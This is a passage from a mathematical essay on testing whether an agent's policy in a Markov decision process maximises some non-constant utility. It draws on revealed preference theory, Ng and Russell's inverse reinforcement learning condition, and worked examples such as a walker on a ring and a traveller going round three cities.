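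Random transitions are a smaller problem. If the agent knows its state but an action may lead to several next states, value can still be defined by averaging over those states. Each choice then gives a comparison between two averages of final utilities. The graph can no longer represent these comparisons, because an arrow only links one single state to another, but they are still linear inequalities in the utilities.

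### The economists' version of the problem

Economists asked whether a shopper could be maximising some utility function, given a list of prices and purchases, long before anyone asked the same about policies. Afriat answered the question for any finite list in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964, published in the *International Economic Review* in 1967). Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, showed how to run the test, recover the shopper's preferences and forecast demand without assuming a particular formula for the utility.

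A constant utility causes the same trouble in revealed preference theory. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, observe that a shopper who is indifferent between all bundles of goods fits every possible list of purchases, so the theory has no testable implications without a further assumption. The usual assumption is *local non-satiation*, which means that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. This is far stronger than requiring that some two outcomes differ in utility.

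If a shopper buys bundle *x* when *y* was affordable, *x* is at least as good as *y*. If *y* was strictly cheaper, the shopper could have afforded any bundle close enough to *y*, and by non-satiation one of those is better than *y*, so *x* is strictly better than *y*. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids any cycle of these comparisons that includes a strict one. By Afriat's theorem, a list of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some non-satiated preference fits it, and a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function then fits it too. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives two simple proofs.

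For a shopper, a single cycle containing a strict comparison rules out every admissible utility. An agent in a Markov decision process has no unspent money to make a comparison strict, so a cycle in its choices only forces the states in that cycle to have equal utility. The policy fails to maximise any non-constant utility only if these ties force all final states to have the same utility.

Dziewulski and colleagues give a similar example from shopping. Two goods are sold only in whole units. On the first day they cost 3 and 2, and the shopper buys one unit of the first. On the second day they cost 2 and 3, and the shopper buys one unit of the second. Each day the shopper buys the more expensive good, which violates the axiom. But buying the cheaper good would save only 1, which isn't enough to buy anything else. A shopper who cares only about the number of units therefore loses nothing,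 being indifferent between the two goods but preferring either to an empty basket.

Economists also distinguish reversed pairs from longer cycles. The weak axiom of revealed preference forbids only reversals between two bundles. Dziewulski and colleagues report that the weak axiom is equivalent to the generalised axiom when there are two goods. In general, one has to check cycles of every length, which Wentworth's definition does not do.

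The survey by Dziewulski and colleagues also covers choices from arbitrary sets, which include the final-state test. Each state and time is one observation, in which the agent picks one final state from the set it could reach. To exclude constant utilities here, economists name an ordering in advance, such as "more money is better", and consider only utilities that increase with it. A theorem by Nishimura, Ok and Quah, reproduced in the survey, gives the corresponding condition on cycles. A policy passes the final-state test exactly when it meets this condition for at least one ordering that puts one possible final state above another and leaves the rest unranked. The economists' test is harder to pass because they fix the ordering before looking at the behaviour.

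Actual shoppers often violate the generalised axiom, and economists most often measure the size of the violation with Afriat's efficiency index. For a given fraction *e*, *x* counts as revealed preferred to *y* only if *y* cost at most *e* times what the shopper spent on *x*. The index is the highest *e* at which a strictly increasing utility fits the purchases. With an index of 0.95, some such utility explains every choice if we allow the shopper to waste a little over 5% of the budget each time. This allowance plays the same role as ε does for a policy, but it is an amount of money, so it doesn't depend on how we scale the utility.

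## Testing a policy against utilities collected at every step

The test for the per-step objective is much older than Wentworth's theorem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit them with the first formal statement of that problem. As Cao and colleagues note, Ng and Russell assumed a deterministic policy and a reward that depends only on the state, which is a utility over states. They wanted to choose one plausible reward from the many that fit an agent's behaviour, but their condition also shows when only constant utilities fit.

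### Ng and Russell's condition

Number the states from 1 to *n*. The condition uses five symbols:

- *R* is a column of *n* numbers, the utility of each state.
- $P_a$ is a table with *n* rows and *n* columns. Row *s* gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*.
- $P_\pi$ is the same kind of table for the policy. Row *s* gives the probabilities for the action that the policy takes in state *s*.
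- *I* is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.
- γ is the discount factor, here strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the starting state counts, so every policy is optimal.

The policy π is optimal for *R* exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\geq\; 0,$$

where "≥ 0" means that no entry of the resulting column is negative. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it in this form. Ng and Russell relabelled the actions so that the policy takes the same action $a_1$ in every state, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* keeps their notation, with $P_{a_1}$ in place of $P_\pi$.

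We can derive the condition from the right. The equation for the value of a state, written for all states at once, is $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$. Rearranging gives $(I - \gamma P_\pi)V = R$, so

$$V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R.$$

The inverse exists because it equals the series $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, which converges when γ is below 1. The entry in row *s* and column *s′* is the discounted number of visits to *s′* by an agent that starts in *s* and follows the policy.

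Multiplying *V* by $P_a$ gives the expected value of the next state if the agent takes action *a* once and then returns to the policy. The condition therefore means that $P_\pi V \geq P_a V$, so no single change of action leads to a better next state on average. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same inequality from the rule that a policy is optimal exactly when it takes a maximising action in every state.

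In the environment of A and B, the always-move policy has

$$P_\pi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{stay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \gamma \\ \gamma & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At γ = 0.9, the last matrix has 5.26 on the diagonal and 4.74 elsewhere. An agent that starts at A makes 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B. Multiplying everything out gives two inequalities, one for each state in which the agent could have stayed:

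$$\frac{R(B) - R(A)}{1+\gamma} \geq 0, \qquad \frac{R(A) - R(B)}{1+\gamma} \geq 0.$$

So R(A) = R(B), as before. For "go to A", the same calculation gives R(A) − R(B) ≥ 0 both for moving away from A and for staying at B. A utility therefore rationalises this policy exactly when it ranks A at least as high as B.

### Searching for a utility with linear programs

With *n* states and *k* actions, the condition consists of *n*(*k* − 1) inequalities, since comparing the policy's own action with itself gives only 0 ≥ 0. Each inequality is linear in the *n* unknown utilities, so together they can serve as the constraints of a linear program, which is a problem of finding numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities, usually while maximising a linear quantity. Standard software solves large linear programs quickly.

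We can't simply look for any solution, because R = 0 always works, and we can't tell a linear program that *R* must be non-constant, because that isn't a linear requirement. But two facts about utilities let us get round this. Adding a constant to every utility changes nothing, so we can fix R = 0 in one state of our choice. A non-constant utility then has some other state where *R* isn't 0, and multiplying all the utilities by a positive number makes *R* equal to 1 or −1 there. This gives the following test:

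1. Choose a state and set its utility to 0.
2. For each of the other *n* − 1 states, check whether the inequalities have a solution with R = 1 in that state, and then whether they have one with R = −1.
3. If any of these programs has a solution, the solution is a non-constant utility that rationalises the policy. If none does, only constant utilities rationalise it.

The test takes at most 2(*n* − 1) programs. An environment with ten states and four actions needs at most 18, with 30 inequalities each. For "always move", we set R(A) = 0 and try R(B) = 1, which breaks the second inequality, and R(B) = −1, which breaks the first. For "go to A", R(B) = −1 satisfies both. The test follows directly from Ng and Russell's condition, but we derived the reduction to these programs here, along with the results below that have no named source.

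Ng and Russell used a linear program for a different purpose. As Dong and Wang reproduce it, the program maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the policy's action and the next best one, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. For a failing policy, every gap is 0, so the program returns R = 0 for any positive λ. But it can also return R = 0 for a policy that passes. For "go to A", it maximises 2(R(A) − R(B)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|), and the solution is R = 0 if λ is greater than 2. So a zero answer from a standard inverse reinforcement learning program doesn't prove that a policy maximises no non-constant utility.

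Komanduru and Honorio (2019) make a related mistake in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each inequality as a point in *n*-dimensional space, with the coefficients of *R* as its coordinates. A reward makes the policy optimal if all these points lie on one side of a plane through the origin, or on the plane itself. They describe a regime in which the points surround the origin and only R = 0 makes the policy optimal. But this regime can't occur with γ below 1. The rows of $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ both add up to 1, so the coefficients in each inequality add up to 0, and R = 1 everywhere also satisfies every inequality. The points therefore all lie on one plane through the origin and can surround the origin only within that plane. Under their classification, some non-zero rewards make "always move" optimal, which is true, but all of those rewards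 are constant. Their method for finding a reward avoids the problem because it requires every inequality to hold by a margin of at least 1, and a constant reward gives a margin of 0.

If a policy fails the test, there is also a short proof of this that one can check by hand. Suppose we can multiply the inequalities by positive weights so that their left-hand sides add up to 0 whatever *R* is. Since the inequalities require each left-hand side to be non-negative, each must then be 0. If only constant utilities satisfy the resulting equations, the policy fails. For "always move", both weights can be 1. By Stiemke's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities, every failing policy has such weights, so we can replace the 2(*n* − 1) linear programs with one that finds the weights and one system of equations.

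### Why the discount factor drops out

The inverse matrix makes the condition look more complicated than it is. Under a fixed policy, every utility gives exactly one value function, and we can also go the other way. Take any *n* numbers *V* and define

$$R = V - \gamma P_\pi V.$$

Then *V* is the value function of the policy for the utility *R*. If *V* equals *c* everywhere, then *R* equals (1 − γ)*c* everywhere. Conversely, if *R* is constant, so is *V*. Non-constant utilities therefore correspond one to one with non-constant value functions.

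So we can look for *V* instead of *R*. A policy maximises some non-constant utility exactly when there is a non-constant *V* with

$$(P_\pi - P_a)V \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The discount factor γ no longer appears, so a policy that passes at one value of γ between 0 and 1 passes at all of them. For this question, it therefore makes no difference whether γ is part of the environment or we can choose it along with the utility. The linear programs also become simpler, because we can run them on *V* without inverting a matrix.

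The utility itself does change with γ. If *R* rationalises a policy at γ, then at another discount factor γ′ the utility

$$R' = R + (\gamma - \gamma')P_\pi V$$

gives every state the same value as before and so rationalises the same policy. The traveller's utility of 3 for home, 0 for the train and 4 for the seaside rationalises the travel policy at γ = 0.9, where the three values are 35.4, 36 and 40. At γ = 0.5, we add 0.4 times the value of the next state to each utility, which gives 17.4, 16 and 20. Subtracting 16 from all three leaves 1.4, 0 and 4. An impatient traveller who makes the trip must therefore like home less, relative to the train and the sea, than a patient one with the original utility. From the trip alone we can't tell which of them we are watching.

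Slightly different versions of this independence result have been in the literature for some time. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* takes a reward over states at one discount factor and constructs another reward with the same value function, and the same set of optimal policies, at any other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that the discount factor does not affect which sets of policies can be the optimal set for some reward. The same sets arise for an agent that always moves to the next state with the highest reward. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same subtraction for rewards that may depend on the action, and shows that for each discount factor exactly one such reward reproduces a given set of optimal values.

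These results concern the whole set of optimal policies or the whole set of values, while the question here is about a single policy. They extend easily to that case because the new reward has the old value function, and a value function is constant only if its reward is constant.

### Deterministic environments

If each action has only one possible outcome, each inequality compares two states. Suppose the policy leads from *s* to *x*, and the agent could have gone to *y* instead. Then the policy is optimal only if V(x) ≥ V(y), so we draw an arrow from *x* to *y*. The graph has all *n* states as points, and the argument used for final states applies with values in place of utilities. A policy therefore maximises no non-constant utility exactly when its graph of next states is strongly connected.

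With ten states and four actions there are at most 30 arrows, one for each action the policy doesn't choose in each state. A state that no action leads into has no arrows, so every policy passes unless we leave that state out, as the final-state test does.

In the travel policy, boarding at home gives an arrow from the train to home, riding on gives one from the seaside to home, and staying by the sea gives one from the seaside to the train. No arrow leaves the set containing home and the train, so we can set V to 0 in those two states and 1 at the seaside. V then has only two values, but at γ = 0.9 the formula for *R* gives three: 0 for home, 0 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.9 for the train and 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 for the seaside. Under this utility, the seaside only just makes up for the unpleasant train, so the traveller at home is indifferent between going and staying.

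These are the same arrows as in the final-state test with one step left. A policy that fails under the per-step objective therefore also fails under the final-state objective if it must be best at every later step. The reverse isn't true. Suppose a bus runs from stop 1 to stop 2, then to stop 3 and back to stop 1, and the driver's only choice is whether to take a short cut from stop 1 straight to stop 3. A driver who never takes it maximises a per-step utility of 1 at stop 2 and 0 elsewhere. But with three steps to go, the final-state objective requires u(2) ≥ u(3) from the last choice at stop 1, u(3) ≥ u(1) from the same choice one step earlier and u(1) ≥ u(2) from the one before that. All three utilities must then be equal, so no non-constant utility over final stops explains the route at every step.

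### Walking round a ring

Whether a policy maximises any non-constant utility can depend on the number of states, even if the policy and the actions look the same from every state. For example, suppose a walker on a ring of *n* positions, with *n* at least 3, can step clockwise or anticlockwise from each position, and its policy is always to step clockwise.

From position *i*, the walker goes to *i* + 1 and could have gone to *i* − 1. So V(i + 1) ≥ V(i − 1) for every *i*, which means that value never falls when we jump two places clockwise. With five positions, these jumps give

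$$V(1) \leq V(3) \leq V(5) \leq V(2) \leq V(4) \leq V(1).$$

All five values are equal, so only constant utilities rationalise the policy. The same holds for every odd *n*, because jumping two places at a time reaches every position on the ring before returning to the start.

Suppose position 1 has utility 1, the other positions have utility 0, and γ is 0.9. A walker who starts at position 1 and always steps clockwise returns every five steps and collects a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.44. A walker who steps back and forth between positions 1 and 2 collects more, 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26.

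With six positions, jumps of two places never get from an odd position to an even one. We obtain

$$V(1) \leq V(3) \leq V(5) \leq V(1), \qquad V(2) \leq V(4) \leq V(6) \leq V(2),$$

and the two groups may have different values. A utility of 1 at odd positions and 0 at even ones rationalises the clockwise policy, and a similar utility exists for every even *n*. However, each step changes the position from odd to even or from even to odd, whichever way the walker goes. At γ = 0.9, every walker earns 5.26 from an odd position and 4.74 from an even one. The utility makes every policy optimal, just as a constant utility does, although it is not constant.

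There are 2ⁿ deterministic policies on the ring. If *n* is even, they all pass, because the odd-even utility rationalises every one. If *n* is odd, only the clockwise and anticlockwise policies fail. Every other policy leaves some position unentered. A policy that enters every position is a permutation, and a permutation that moves each position to a neighbouring one must either turn the whole ring or swap neighbours in pairs. Swapping in pairs is impossible when the number of positions is odd.

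The difference between odd and even disappears if the walker can also stay put. The policy goes to *i* + 1 when it could have remained at *i*, so to be optimal it needs V(i + 1) ≥ V(i) all the way round. All values are then equal, and "always clockwise" fails for every *n*. With two positions, this is the always-move policy again. The policy never takes the extra action, so the walker passes up every chance to remain at an odd position, where staying would earn 10 instead of 5.26.

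### When the probabilities are estimates

Someone who tests a real agent usually has to estimate the transition probabilities, and errors in those estimates can overturn some verdicts more easily than others. Small enough errors never overturn a failing verdict. If a policy fails, every candidate *V*, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, breaks some inequality by at least a fixed amount, and errors too small to make up that amount can't repair it. For "always move" the amount is 1, the whole range. For the clockwise policy on an odd ring of *n* positions it is only 1/(*n* − 1), or a thousandth of the range when there are 1,001 positions, because the values can fall by small, equal steps most of the way round and then rise in one jump.

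A policy that passes only because of ties is much more sensitive. On a ring of four positions the clockwise policy passes, but suppose that clockwise steps from positions 1 and 2 have a small probability ε of leaving the walker in place. The inequalities become

- from position 1: (1 − ε)V(2) + εV(1) ≥ V(4);
- from position 2: (1 − ε)V(3) + εV(2) ≥ V(1);
- from position 3: V(4) ≥ V(2);
- from position 4: V(1) ≥ V(3).

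Positions 1 and 3 together give V(1) ≥ V(2), and position 4 gives V(1) ≥ V(3). But position 2 requires an average of V(2) and V(3) to be at least V(1), so these three values must be equal, and V(4) must then equal them too. So the policy fails however small ε is. If only the step from position 1 is unreliable, the old values of 1 and 0 still satisfy all four inequalities and the policy passes.

Komanduru and Honorio found the same sensitivity in learning a reward from data. When some inequalities can hold only as ties, a small estimation error can change whether they appear to hold, and no finite number of observations guarantees a correct answer. If some reward makes all the inequalities strict, a finite sample is enough. Their bound on the number of observations grows with the square of the number of states and with 1/β², where β is the margin by which the inequalities hold.

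### Judging from one starting state

So far the policy has had to be optimal from every state. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives the general rule for an agent with one given start. A policy is optimal from that start exactly when it takes an optimal action in every state it reaches from there with non-zero probability.

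If the agent never visits some state *x*, the policy passes because it maximises the utility from the lemma about unentered states, which is 0 at *x* and 1 elsewhere. If the agent visits every state, the policy has to be optimal in all of them, so the result is the same as in the ordinary test. A policy therefore fails from a single start only if it visits every state and also fails the ordinary test.

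The clockwise walker on an odd ring therefore still fails, as does "always move", but the two traveller policies that failed earlier now pass, as does "always stay". The traveller who stays at home, but would shuttle between the train and the sea if away, visits only home when starting there and only the other two states otherwise.

In the environment with *n* states where the agent can move to any state in one step, only the permutations that visit every state in a single cycle still fail from a single start. There are (*n* − 1)! of them. With four states, that is 6 policies out of 256, instead of 24. With ten states, it is 362,880 out of ten billion, or about 0.0036%.

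The more lenient standard suits an observer who has only watched the agent act from one starting state. But because it is lenient, we learn little when a policy passes it. A rock that stays wherever it is passes, because it maximises a utility of 1 for its present position and 0 for every other position, though we need a new utility if someone moves the rock.

### Policies that randomise

A policy may also choose its action at random, with fixed probabilities in each state. Ng and Russell's condition still applies if each row of $P_\pi$ is the average of the rows for the actions the policy uses, weighted by their probabilities. In each state, the average value of the next state under the policy must then be at least as high as under any single action. An average can be as high as every number in it only if those numbers are equal, so the actions the policy uses in a state must be exactly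 tied, and no unused action may be better.

In a deterministic environment, we draw arrows in both directions between any two next states that the policy randomises between, then check whether the graph is strongly connected, as before. In the environment of A and B, randomising at one state is enough to make a policy fail. For example, a policy that randomises at A is optimal only if staying at A and going to B are equally good, so V(A) = V(B) and the utility is constant. But on an even ring, every randomising policy passes, because the odd-even utility makes all actions at each state equally good.

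A policy that randomises can still maximise a non-constant utility. Suppose the traveller flips a coin on the train to decide between home and the sea, and stays wherever the train arrives. A utility of 1 for home and the sea and 0 for the train rationalises this policy, because the coin only decides between equally good places.

A randomising policy maximises a utility exactly when every deterministic policy it mixes also maximises that utility. "Go to A" and "go to B" each maximise some non-constant utility, but never the same one, so a policy that mixes them maximises none.

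Because the test requires exact ties, it is harsh on an agent that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose an agent always stays at A and, at B, moves with probability 0.999 and stays with probability 0.001. With u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0 and γ = 0.9, it earns 8.9991 from B, while the best possible is 9. It still fails, since an agent that chooses randomly between moving and staying passes only if the two are tied. If the agent instead always chooses to move and the environment blocks one move in a thousand, each sequence of states is as probable as before, but the policy passes. The result depends on whether we attribute the slips to the agent or to its environment, and we can't determine this from a record of visited states alone. Cao and colleagues avoid the need for exact ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the objective, but an agent with this bonus no longer maximises a utility over states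 alone.

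## Letting the utility depend on actions, resources or history

If the utility may depend on the action as well as the state, the reward that made "always move" optimal can be generalised to any deterministic policy. The utility is 1 for the action the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action.

At γ = 0.9, an agent that always moves between A and B then receives 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An agent that stays once and moves from then on misses the first reward and receives 0.9 × 10 = 9. In any environment, deterministic or stochastic, an agent that follows the policy receives 1/(1 − γ) from every state. An agent that begins with a different action receives at most γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 less, so the policy is uniquely optimal.

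The rewards can't differ too much between states, though. Cao and colleagues write that, if each state has a unique optimal action, one could give that action any positive reward and the other actions 0, but this can fail. Suppose γ = 0.9, staying gives a reward of 1 at A and 100 at B, and moving gives 0. Staying at A for ever is worth 10, but moving to B and staying there is worth 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so "always stay" is not optimal. Making the smallest positive reward at least γ times the largest is enough to prevent this.

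We can also write down every state-action utility that rationalises a given policy. Choose any number *v(s)* for each state and any penalty *d(s, a)* ≥ 0 for each action, with a penalty of 0 for the policy's own action. Then set

$$u(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - d(s,a).$$

Under this utility, *v(s)* is the value of each state, and *d(s, a)* is what the agent loses by taking action *a* once before returning to the policy. Setting every *v(s)* to 1/(1 − γ), and *d(s, a)* to 1 for every wrong action, gives the utility that assigns 1 to the policy's actions and 0 to all others.

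A utility over states gives the same number for every action in a state. The penalty for an action must then equal γ times the fall in the expected value of the next state, compared with the policy's action. If the action leads to a better next state than the policy's action does, the penalty is negative, which the formula doesn't permit. The requirement that no penalty be negative is Ng and Russell's condition. When the utility may depend on actions, we can choose any penalties the formula permits, so every policy maximises some non-constant utility.

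This freedom also makes "non-constant" a much weaker requirement. Set all the penalties to 0, with v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 and γ = 0.9. Leaving A then earns 1, staying at A earns 0.1, leaving B earns −0.9 and staying at B earns 0. These four numbers all differ, yet every policy earns a total of 1 from A and 0 from B. Cao and colleagues recall a 1999 result by Ng and others that adding terms of this kind to a reward, known as *shaping*, never changes which policies are optimal. The odd-even utility also made every policy optimal on an even ring, but with state-action utilities, every environment with at least two states has a non-constant utility that does this.

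### Payments that depend on the whole past

Some policies choose each action based on the whole history so far. Rohin Shah gave a version of the recipe for these policies in 2018. His utility is 1 if the agent takes the action the policy would take after that history, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy earns 1 at every step, and any other course of action earns less.

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use a similar construction to argue that some reward function would produce only acceptable behaviour. They take a set *H* of acceptable histories and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in *H*. They assume only that *H* is not empty, which isn't quite enough when chance is involved. If *H* contains only histories in which a coin lands heads, no policy can be certain of staying in *H*. The problem disappears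 if *H* consists of all the histories that one particular policy can produce, because that policy stays in *H* however the coin lands.

Under this second rule, an agent that deviates from the policy once gets no reward from then on, because its history will always contain the deviation. Under Shah's rule, the agent can return to the policy and earn reward again. One of Leike's co-authors, commenting on Shah's post, argued that the permanent loss is necessary, because otherwise the agent might deviate to earn more reward later, for instance by avoiding a state in which the run ends. Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends, in which case either rule works.

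A small example confirms both points. A walker on a cliff path can step off, which ends the run, or go to an inn and stay there for ever. The policy is to step off from the path and, if at the inn, to stay. Under Shah's rule with γ = 0.9, stepping off gives a total reward of 1. Going to the inn gives 0 at first and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9, so the policy isn't optimal. Nor is it optimal for any other γ above ½. If departing from the policy once instead reduces all later rewards to 0, going to the inn gives a total of 0 and stepping off is best.

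The forfeit matters only when the agent's choices affect how long the rewards continue. If every run lasts exactly *T* steps, the policy earns *T* without discounting and an agent that deviates from it earns at most *T* − 1. We can also extend the walker's run by adding a final state where the agent keeps collecting 1 per step. Stepping off then earns 10, and the inn still earns 9.

Under the forfeit, every action earns 0 forever once the agent deviates from the policy, so the policy is only tied for best from then on. By contrast, Shah's rule keeps the policy uniquely optimal after every history, provided the run doesn't end.

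A history utility can make "always stay" and "always move" the only optimal policies among the four between A and B, which no state-action utility can do. Suppose the agent earns 1 at each step until it changes action, and nothing from then on. "Always stay" and "always move" both earn 10 from either state. "Go to A" also earns 10 from A, where it always stays, but from B it moves once and then stays, so it earns only 1. Similarly, "go to B" earns only 1 from A.

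### Why the date alone does not help

A utility could depend on the time as well as the state, but not on actions or history. For example, the seaside might be worth 4 in summer and 1 in winter. However its values vary with time, such a utility still fails to rationalise "always move".

Let V(s, t) be the value of state *s* at time *t*. At every step, the policy moves from A to B and from B to A, even though it could have stayed. For both moves to be optimal, V(A, t) must equal V(B, t) at every time after the start. If V(t) is this common value, the utility of either state at time *t* is V(t) − γV(t + 1). Utility may therefore vary over time, but after the start it must always be the same for A and B. It can differ between them at the start, because no policy can change where the agent starts.

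The argument extends to every policy that doesn't change over time. At each time after the start, the values must satisfy the same inequalities as under a fixed utility. If those inequalities force all states to have equal values, then all states must also have equal utility at each time. A policy that fails the ordinary per-step test therefore also fails when the utility may depend on time.

This is no longer true if we judge the policy from a single start. An agent that starts at A and always moves is at A at even times and at B at odd times. A utility of 1 for A at even times, 1 for B at odd times and 0 otherwise makes its route uniquely optimal. In a deterministic environment, the policy and a known start determine the agent's state at each time, so a utility that depends on state and time can reward keeping to the route. If the agent starts at B instead, "always move" gets a utility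 of 0 at every time.

Wentworth remarks that any policy is optimal for some non-trivial rewards if we can freely choose the rewards at earlier steps. He proves this by rewarding whatever the policy does by enough to outweigh all later rewards. This requires the earlier rewards to depend on actions or transitions. If they depend only on the state and the time, the policy "always move" is a counterexample.

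For "always stay" to be optimal, each reward for staying must be at least as large as the whole range of the final utility. Suppose the final utility is 1 at A and 0 at B, and the agent receives a reward *c* each time it stays. An agent at B can gain 1 at the end by moving to A, but it gives up one reward to do so, so "always stay" is optimal exactly when *c* is at least 1. Wentworth infers that if a system fails his test but still maximises some utility, "short-range, myopic objectives" must dominate its behaviour.

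That is right for "always stay" but too strong in general. In the circle of 1,001 outcomes, each choice gives up at most a thousandth of the utility difference between the best and worst outcomes. With one step to go, a reward of that size for each of the policy's choices is enough to make the policy optimal. The reward outweighs the final utility at each choice where the two conflict, but it is tiny compared with the final utility's full range.

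### The traveller who pays to go round in a circle

Letting the utility depend on resources such as money can also change whether a policy maximises a non-constant utility. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* credits Steve Omohundro with a similar, older remark that someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland will waste a lot of money on taxi rides.

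Suppose first that the states are just the three cities, and that the traveller may always stay put. Each leg of the trip shows that the next city has at least as high a value as the present one, so

$$V(\text{San Francisco}) \leq V(\text{San Jose}) \leq V(\text{Berkeley}) \leq V(\text{San Francisco}).$$

All three values are equal, and so are the utilities. No non-constant utility over cities fits this behaviour.

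Ngo notes that this verdict assumes the traveller can stay in a city. The verdict holds without that option if the traveller can go round in either direction, because the trip is then the clockwise walk on a ring of three positions, which also maximises no non-constant utility over states. But if the traveller must leave each city by a single one-way road, the trip maximises any utility.

Even if travel were free, the traveller's policy would not maximise any non-constant utility over cities. The result changes if the state includes the traveller's money as well as the city. Suppose the traveller starts in San Francisco with $150, travels on from any city while there is money for the fare, and stays put once it runs out. Let the utility be the number of $50 fares paid so far. The policy maximises this utility because the traveller can't spend the money any faster. At γ = 0.9, the trip has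 a total discounted utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 24.39, compared with 0 for staying in San Francisco.

A utility that fits can't treat the money as a good thing. Each leg again gives an inequality between values:

$$V(\text{San Francisco}, 0) \geq V(\text{Berkeley}, 50) \geq V(\text{San Jose}, 100) \geq V(\text{San Francisco}, 150).$$

With no money, the traveller has to stay in San Francisco, so the value there is *u*(San Francisco, 0)/(1 − γ). With $150, the traveller could choose to stay for ever, so the value is at least *u*(San Francisco, 150)/(1 − γ). It follows that

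$$u(\text{San Francisco}, 0) \geq u(\text{San Francisco}, 150).$$

Any utility over city and money that is consistent with the trip assigns San Francisco with no money at least as high a value as San Francisco with $150. If we also require more money to be strictly better in the same city, no utility is consistent with the trip, however differently it values the cities. Omohundro makes this further assumption about money when he calls the taxi fares a waste.

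The traveller may enjoy the ride. The states so far don't distinguish a taste for travel from a taste for being poor, because riding is the only way to spend money. Suppose the traveller can also throw $50 into the bay without leaving the city. Someone who rides from San Francisco to San Jose could now have stayed in San Francisco and ended with the same amount of money, so San Jose must have at least as high a value as San Francisco at that amount. The same argument applies to the other two legs, so the three cities must have equal values and equal utilities at every amount below the initial $150. Any utility that fits the trip then makes throwing the money away just as good as riding.

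A utility on the legs themselves can describe someone who likes riding and would rather not lose money. If each ride is worth $60 to the traveller and costs $50, every leg gains 10 and throwing the fare away loses 50, so the trip is the best plan. Including a count of past rides in the state would also work, since two travellers with the same money could then have different utilities.

### States that record the past

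Money helps because it partly records what the agent has done. A full record isn't always necessary. For "always move", each state can consist of just the agent's previous and present positions, which gives the four states AA, AB, BA and BB. The policy only enters AB and BA, so a utility of 1 for those two and 0 for AA and BB rationalises it. This is a utility over states, but it is equivalent to a utility on transitions between the original two states.

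If the state records every earlier position, the environment becomes a tree, in which every policy passes the final-state test from a fixed start. For example, an agent that starts at A with three steps to go has eight possible histories, and "always move" produces ABAB. That policy maximises a final-state utility that is 1 for ABAB and 0 for the other seven histories.

If the agent may also start at B, we need a second tree, in which "always move" produces BABA, and that history also gets a utility of 1. With only two states, the final utilities had to be equal because an agent could reach either state from either start. Once the state contains the history, an agent that starts at A can't reach any history that begins with B, so this constraint no longer applies.

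After a lapse, every remaining history scores 0, so this utility doesn't favour any action over another. The policy becomes uniquely optimal from every history if the final utility is instead the number of times the agent has followed it. Each lapse then reduces the final utility by exactly 1, whatever happened before. This final utility is the undiscounted sum of Shah's utility over the history.

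Ngo argues that a real traveller never returns to exactly the same state. A traveller who gets back to San Francisco is older, may be sunburnt and remembers the trip. If all such differences count as differences in state, no series of choices can reveal an inconsistency. He also considers the argument that the present state of the universe contains all the information about its past, because the laws of physics are reversible. He limits his claims to large-scale events, where records do disappear. A utility over states therefore restricts behaviour only if the description of the states omits some of the past, and someone has to decide which parts to omit.

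### Policies that randomise

A state-action utility can also rationalise a policy that randomises. If we give a utility of 1 to each action that the policy sometimes takes in a given state and 0 to the rest, the policy is optimal. But so is any other policy that uses the same actions, whether it chooses between them with equal probability or takes one of them 99% of the time. An agent that maximises expected utility randomises only between equally good actions, so no utility can make a particular set of probabilities uniquely optimal.

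Cao and colleagues change the objective so that the odds carry information. At each step the agent earns its ordinary utility plus λ times the *entropy* of its choice,

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Entropy is 0 if the agent is certain to take one action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. With λ above 0, the optimal policy takes every action with positive probability, and better actions with higher probability. As λ approaches 0, the agent comes closer to an ordinary maximiser.

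Their Theorem 1 takes any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any choice of a number *v(s)* for each state. Exactly one state-action utility then makes this policy optimal and gives the states these values:

$$u(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

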